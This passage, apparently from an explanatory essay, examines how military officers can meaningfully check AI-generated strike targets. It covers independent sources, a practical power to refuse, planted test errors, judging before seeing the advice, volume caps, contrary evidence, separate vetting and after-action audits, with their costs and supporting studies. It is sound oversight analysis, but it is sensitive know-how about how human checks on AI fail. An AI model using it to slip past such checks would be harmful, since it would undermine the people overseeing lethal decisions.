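**Independent information** is harder to define than the House bill suggests. At Minab, the database entry describing the school as part of a naval base was a non-AI source. A commander who checked an AI-generated target against it would have found that they agreed. A human analyst's report isn't an independent check either if the analyst wrote it from the software's summary. The second source has to have a different origin from the first and be recent enough to show a change. A new photograph or a call to someone who knows the area might meet both conditions.

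**A practical power to refuse** depends on what happens after an officer refuses. The inspector could compare the paperwork for a refusal with that for an approval, and ask whether officers who refused had lost assignments or faced questions about their output. The inspector could also check whether a refusal stopped the strike or only sent the file to other officers until one approved it.

**A record of catching errors** means that the officer rejects unsound recommendations much more often than sound ones. This condition deserves the most weight, because the other three only give the officer the chance to decide well. An officer who spends three seconds on each file and rejects most of the planted errors checks the recommendations more effectively than one who spends ten minutes and approves nine errors in ten.

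Such a record needs a fair number of cases. An officer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors scores 80 per cent, but with only 50 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent. Results from a whole unit would give a more precise figure.

An approval is not a real check on the software if the approver had no time to look at the recommendation, nothing to compare it with, or no way to refuse it. On Abraham's account, the approvals of Lavender's names would fail this test, and the Patriot crews in Iraq were not in a much better position. The Minab strike is harder to assess because the public does not know what the approving officer saw or had time to read.

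### Evidence for the safeguards, and what they cost

Every safeguard takes people or time. This table uses the earlier example of a 20-person cell, which can properly check 120 targets an hour at ten minutes each. The table's assumptions are invented to give a sense of scale.

| Safeguard | Assumed cost | Real targets checked per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 120 |
| Planted test errors | One file in 20 is a test | 114 |
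| Judging before seeing the advice | Two extra minutes per file | 100 |
| A cap on volume | No extra work, but anything above the cap waits | 120 at most |
| Showing contrary evidence | Five extra minutes per file | 80 |
| Separate vetting staff | A second person spends ten minutes on each file | 60 |
| After-action audit | Two people do audits full-time | 108 |

A cell that used all six safeguards would check about 38 real targets an hour. The US Army hopes for 1,000 decisions an hour, so commanders will want to know which safeguards work.

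The evidence for **planted test errors** comes from airports and laboratories. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports add fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to measure their performance. Wolfe's group later found that a short spell of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. However, much of the effect came from a greater willingness to report a target, which also produces false alarms.

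In a 2008 experiment that bears more directly on advice, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained people to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid. Those who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, though some people still followed a wrong diagnosis. The main difficulty with planting false targets to test military staff is safety, since a false target must never reach a pilot. Armies could run these tests in exercises first, and in live work only on files that the system withdraws before an order goes out.

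**Judging before seeing the advice** has support from medicine. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI. The extra step did not make them slower overall, so the two minutes in the table may be too high.

But they became less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Writing down an answer seems to make people more attached to it, so they reject some bad advice but also some good advice. Answering first may therefore suit strikes on buildings better than missile defence. The West Point cadets also answered first, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it cannot show how much the order helped them. An army could test this cheaply by hiding Maven's yellow boxes from half of its analysts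 during an exercise.

American law already imposes a **cap on volume** in laboratories that read cervical smear tests. In the 1980s journalists found that some of these laboratories were rushing technicians and missing cancers. Federal rules now limit a technician to 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide. Technicians could work faster once computers began to pick out the areas to examine, but a professional task force recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day because higher workloads were associated with missed abnormalities.

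This is a close civilian parallel to targeting software, including the finding that automation made the old cap too high. But the evidence comes from comparing workloads rather than from randomised trials, and Greipl doubts that time limits and similar restrictions will be enough. In missile defence, where operators must respond immediately, a cap would stop them from responding to some missiles.

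**Showing contrary evidence** is a partial remedy for confirmation bias. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced their bias, while asking them to be fair did not. Explanations that support the machine's answer can do harm, because they made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct in a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues.

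The evidence from intelligence work is less encouraging. Many agencies teach analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts list several explanations and look for evidence against each. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in 2019. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps, the evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. Of the people tested in these studies, these analysts are the most similar to targeting staff. A simpler version might work better, such as a single line giving the strongest reason to think a building is civilian.

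Separate vetting staff help only if they check independently. Linda Skitka's group found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulator missed as many problems that the automated aid hadn't flagged, and followed as many of its wrong instructions, as people working alone. A follow-up with professional pilots also found no clear advantage for crews. Each member may have assumed that the other was checking, as the officers on the Vincennes appear to have done.

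A vetting team should therefore form its own view before it learns what the first analyst concluded, and it should answer to someone other than the commander who wants the target list. This makes it the most demanding safeguard in the table. It need not delay planned strikes on fixed sites, but a full second check will often take too long when the target is a moving launcher.

An **after-action audit** barely delays a strike. It can't save the people killed in that strike, but it may improve later decisions. In another experiment from 2000 by Skitka and colleagues, participants who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not help, which suggests that an army should question officers about accuracy rather than how many files they cleared.

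Medicine gives an idea of the size of the benefit. A 2012 review by Noah Ivers and colleagues covered 140 trials in which health workers received feedback on their past performance. The feedback typically improved adherence to good practice by 4.3 percentage points, and by more when performance had been poor to begin with. Military auditors would have the harder task of finding out what a strike had hit. They would also need to examine refusals, because officers audited only for civilian deaths would learn that refusing is always safe.
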